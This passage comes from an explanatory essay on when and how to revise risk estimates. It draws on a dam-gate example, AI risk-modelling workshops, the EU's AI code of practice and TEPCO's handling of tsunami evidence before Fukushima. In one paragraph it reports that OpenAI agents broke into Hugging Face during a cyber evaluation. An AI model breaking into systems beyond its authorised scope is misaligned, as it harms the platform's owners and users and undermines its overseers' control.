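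Evidence about rare events also tends to lower an estimate slightly many times and occasionally raise it a lot. Under the engineer's original distribution, the gate has a 99% chance of passing the next storm test, which would lower its estimated failure probability from 1% to 0.98%, and a 1% chance of failing, which would raise it to 2.9%. The average of these two possible estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 1%.

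A careful engineer will therefore usually lower an estimate many times by small amounts and occasionally raise it by a large one. A reviewer shouldn't take the steady fall as a sign of bias or the jump as a sign of panic. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which release a few very informative results.

The advice to start from past frequencies and revisit an estimate often should still hold. The study also found that people who more often returned to a question and re-entered the same forecast were slightly less accurate. This is a reason to be suspicious of a yearly review that always ends with "no change", though it doesn't prove that leaving an estimate unchanged is wrong.

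### Dates and triggers

An organisation can review its estimates on fixed dates or whenever a review trigger occurs. A review trigger is an event or finding, named in advance, that requires someone to review an estimate. For the gate, a trigger could be a failed test, a new maintenance contractor or the failure of a similar gate at another dam.

Jackson and colleagues met with 22 experts at a workshop on AI risk modeling and discussed when to update a model. The experts didn't agree on how often to update, but they generally thought that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt updates, rather than fixed schedules alone. Their examples included the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, the results of a capability test and the failure of a core assumption. Modelers who follow only a fixed schedule may update too slowly when the field moves fast and waste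 effort when nothing has changed.

Triggers work only if someone knows what the model assumes. The workshop therefore called for a system that tracks the assumptions behind every input, the evidence for each assumption, and the modelers' confidence in it. A cyber risk model might assume, for example, that a certain attack requires an expert. If incident reports or records of how people use an AI system show novices carrying it out, the modeler can use the system for tracking assumptions to find every estimate that depends on this one. Without it, the modeler might update one branch and leave three others out of date.

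A sensitive trigger produces false alarms, and an insensitive one misses real changes. Suppose the owner tests the gate in 20 storms a year:

| Review trigger | Chance of a review in a year if the gate fails 1% of the time | If it fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failed test | 18% | 88% |
| At least two failed tests | 1.7% | 61% |

The first trigger is probably better here. It causes an unnecessary review about once every five or six years, but a short review is a small burden compared with the risk of relying on a worn gate for another year.

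A review triggered by an event happens only if someone notices the event, recognises that it meets the definition and reports it, possibly to a manager who won't welcome the news. Slow changes, such as rust or the growth of a town below a dam, may never produce a qualifying event. A scheduled yearly review is a useful backstop for these cases, as long as the reviewer has to state what evidence they looked for.

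The European Union's code for AI developers combines both methods. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to meet part of their duties under the EU's AI Act, and it has a safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. According to the law firm BCLP, developers who sign the code must carry out an assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern that their safety framework is inadequate or that they aren't following it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must also complete the risk management process before releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one.

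A release is a good trigger for a review because everyone can see whether it has happened. Concern about a framework is harder to use as a trigger because the people best placed to judge the framework often work for the developer. The code also requires the developer to report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market, which at least lets someone outside the company compare successive assessments.

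A serious incident is another obvious reason to review an estimate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Investigations followed, and OpenAI paused some of its training in response. But no published quantitative risk assessment seems to have given a probability before the incident and then revised it because of the incident, so readers can't check from published figures how much anyone's estimate of the risk changed.

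Updates can also be misleading when a model covers only part of the risk. The workshop participants worried that many AI risk models may give only a lower bound, because they include few of the possible scenarios. Such a model can still help someone compare safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. If the dam model included only floods and earthquakes, its total would be 90 instead of 100. Adding the other scenarios later would make the dam look more dangerous even though the risk hadn't changed. The modeler should report changes due to new evidence separately from changes due to wider coverage.

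If the estimates inside the model are too high, their sum may not even be a lower bound. A model with 75 failures from floods and 30 from earthquakes would give 105, which is above the true total despite the omissions.

### Fukushima

Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is a clear example of a failed review. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the site to about 14 or 15 metres above sea level. The ground around the four oldest reactors was at 10 metres, so the water there was about 4 or 5 metres deep. It disabled most of the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

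The plant's original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. By then there was evidence for much larger waves:

| Evidence | Who had it | What it implied |
|---|---|---|
| Sand left far inland by a tsunami in the year 869 | Geologists, who published studies from around 1990. TEPCO used a model of the event in 2008 and told the regulator its results in 2009. | A wave of about 9 metres at the plant |
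| Official earthquake assessment of 2002 | The Japanese government, which published it | A large tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima |
| Flooding study of 2006 | The regulator and the power companies | Water above ground level could cut off all power |
| TEPCO's calculation of 2008, based on the 2002 assessment | TEPCO, which gave it to the regulator on 7 March 2011 | A wave of up to 15.7 metres |

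TEPCO's managers doubted the 2002 assessment because no earthquake like that had been recorded off Fukushima. In July 2008 they decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question before they changed the estimate. A sea wall would have been expensive and taken years to build. The company didn't install temporary protection while it waited, and the study was still unfinished when the tsunami came. The regulator had ordered plants to recheck their earthquake and tsunami safety in 2006, but it let them delay the work.

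The managers' doubts were reasonable, but they didn't justify leaving the estimate alone. The 2002 assessment gave about a 6% chance of such an earthquake in any particular stretch of the trench within 30 years, or roughly one in 500 a year. Suppose a sceptic thought there was only a 1% chance that the assessment was right about Fukushima, and that even then only one such earthquake in ten would flood the reactors. The yearly chance of a flood would still be

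1/500 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 500,000

which is twice the cut-off of one in a million that American analysts use for core damage. Since the 2006 study had shown that a flood could cut off all power, the scenario needed a branch of its own even for someone who thought the assessment was almost certainly wrong.

Hindsight makes the evidence look clearer than it was. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, partly because it didn't think the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to oblige them to shut down the plant. Japan's Supreme Court later upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive. But revising an estimate or moving an emergency generator uphill takes much less evidence than closing a plant, let alone convicting someone.

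The owner of the Tokai nuclear plant, further down the coast, did act in time. After an outside body, the Ibaraki Prefecture government, published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007, the owner built a taller wall around the seawater pumps that cooled the emergency generators. The 2011 tsunami didn't reach the top of the wall. Water came in through openings that workers hadn't finished sealing and stopped one pump, but the other two kept running.

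### Who can reopen an estimate

Fukushima had both review triggers and a scheduled review, but TEPCO could decide how seriously to take the new evidence and would have had to pay for any work a higher estimate required. The same conflict of interest exists at the dam, where the owner pays for repairs, the contractor could lose the maintenance work, and the engineer may not want to admit a mistake. Each of them should be able to reopen the estimate for the gate, and none should be able to stop someone else from reopening it.

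That power should therefore also belong to someone outside the organisation that bears the cost. A regulator is the natural choice, but Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 Japan replaced it with a more independent body and gave that body the legal power to apply new safety requirements to existing plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by its own account, similarly insisted in 1998 that the American precursor programme stay independent of the staff who license plants.

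Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted AI developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models with independent information. They also warned against letting the same organisation help a developer with its model and later audit it. Outsiders can't challenge an estimate without seeing the evidence, so participants suggested legal protection for people who disclose risks in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's aviation safety reporting system, which exists because airlines hesitated to share data directly with their regulator.

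A broad right to reopen estimates could swamp the engineer with complaints from competitors, campaigners or neighbours who dislike the dam. A sensible filter is to require each request to cite new evidence or a specific recorded assumption that no longer holds. Starting a review should require less evidence than changing the estimate, because the review is meant to determine whether the estimate should change.

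The review also needs a deadline. Until the review ends, the model should show both figures, such as "2 failures per 100,000 years, under review, possibly 20". If the reviewers miss the deadline, the owner should have to plan for the higher figure until they finish, as long as that figure comes from a documented calculation. Under that rule, TEPCO could still have asked the engineers' society for a second opinion in 2008, but if the society had missed the deadline, TEPCO would have had to prepare for a wave of 15.7 metres until it answered.
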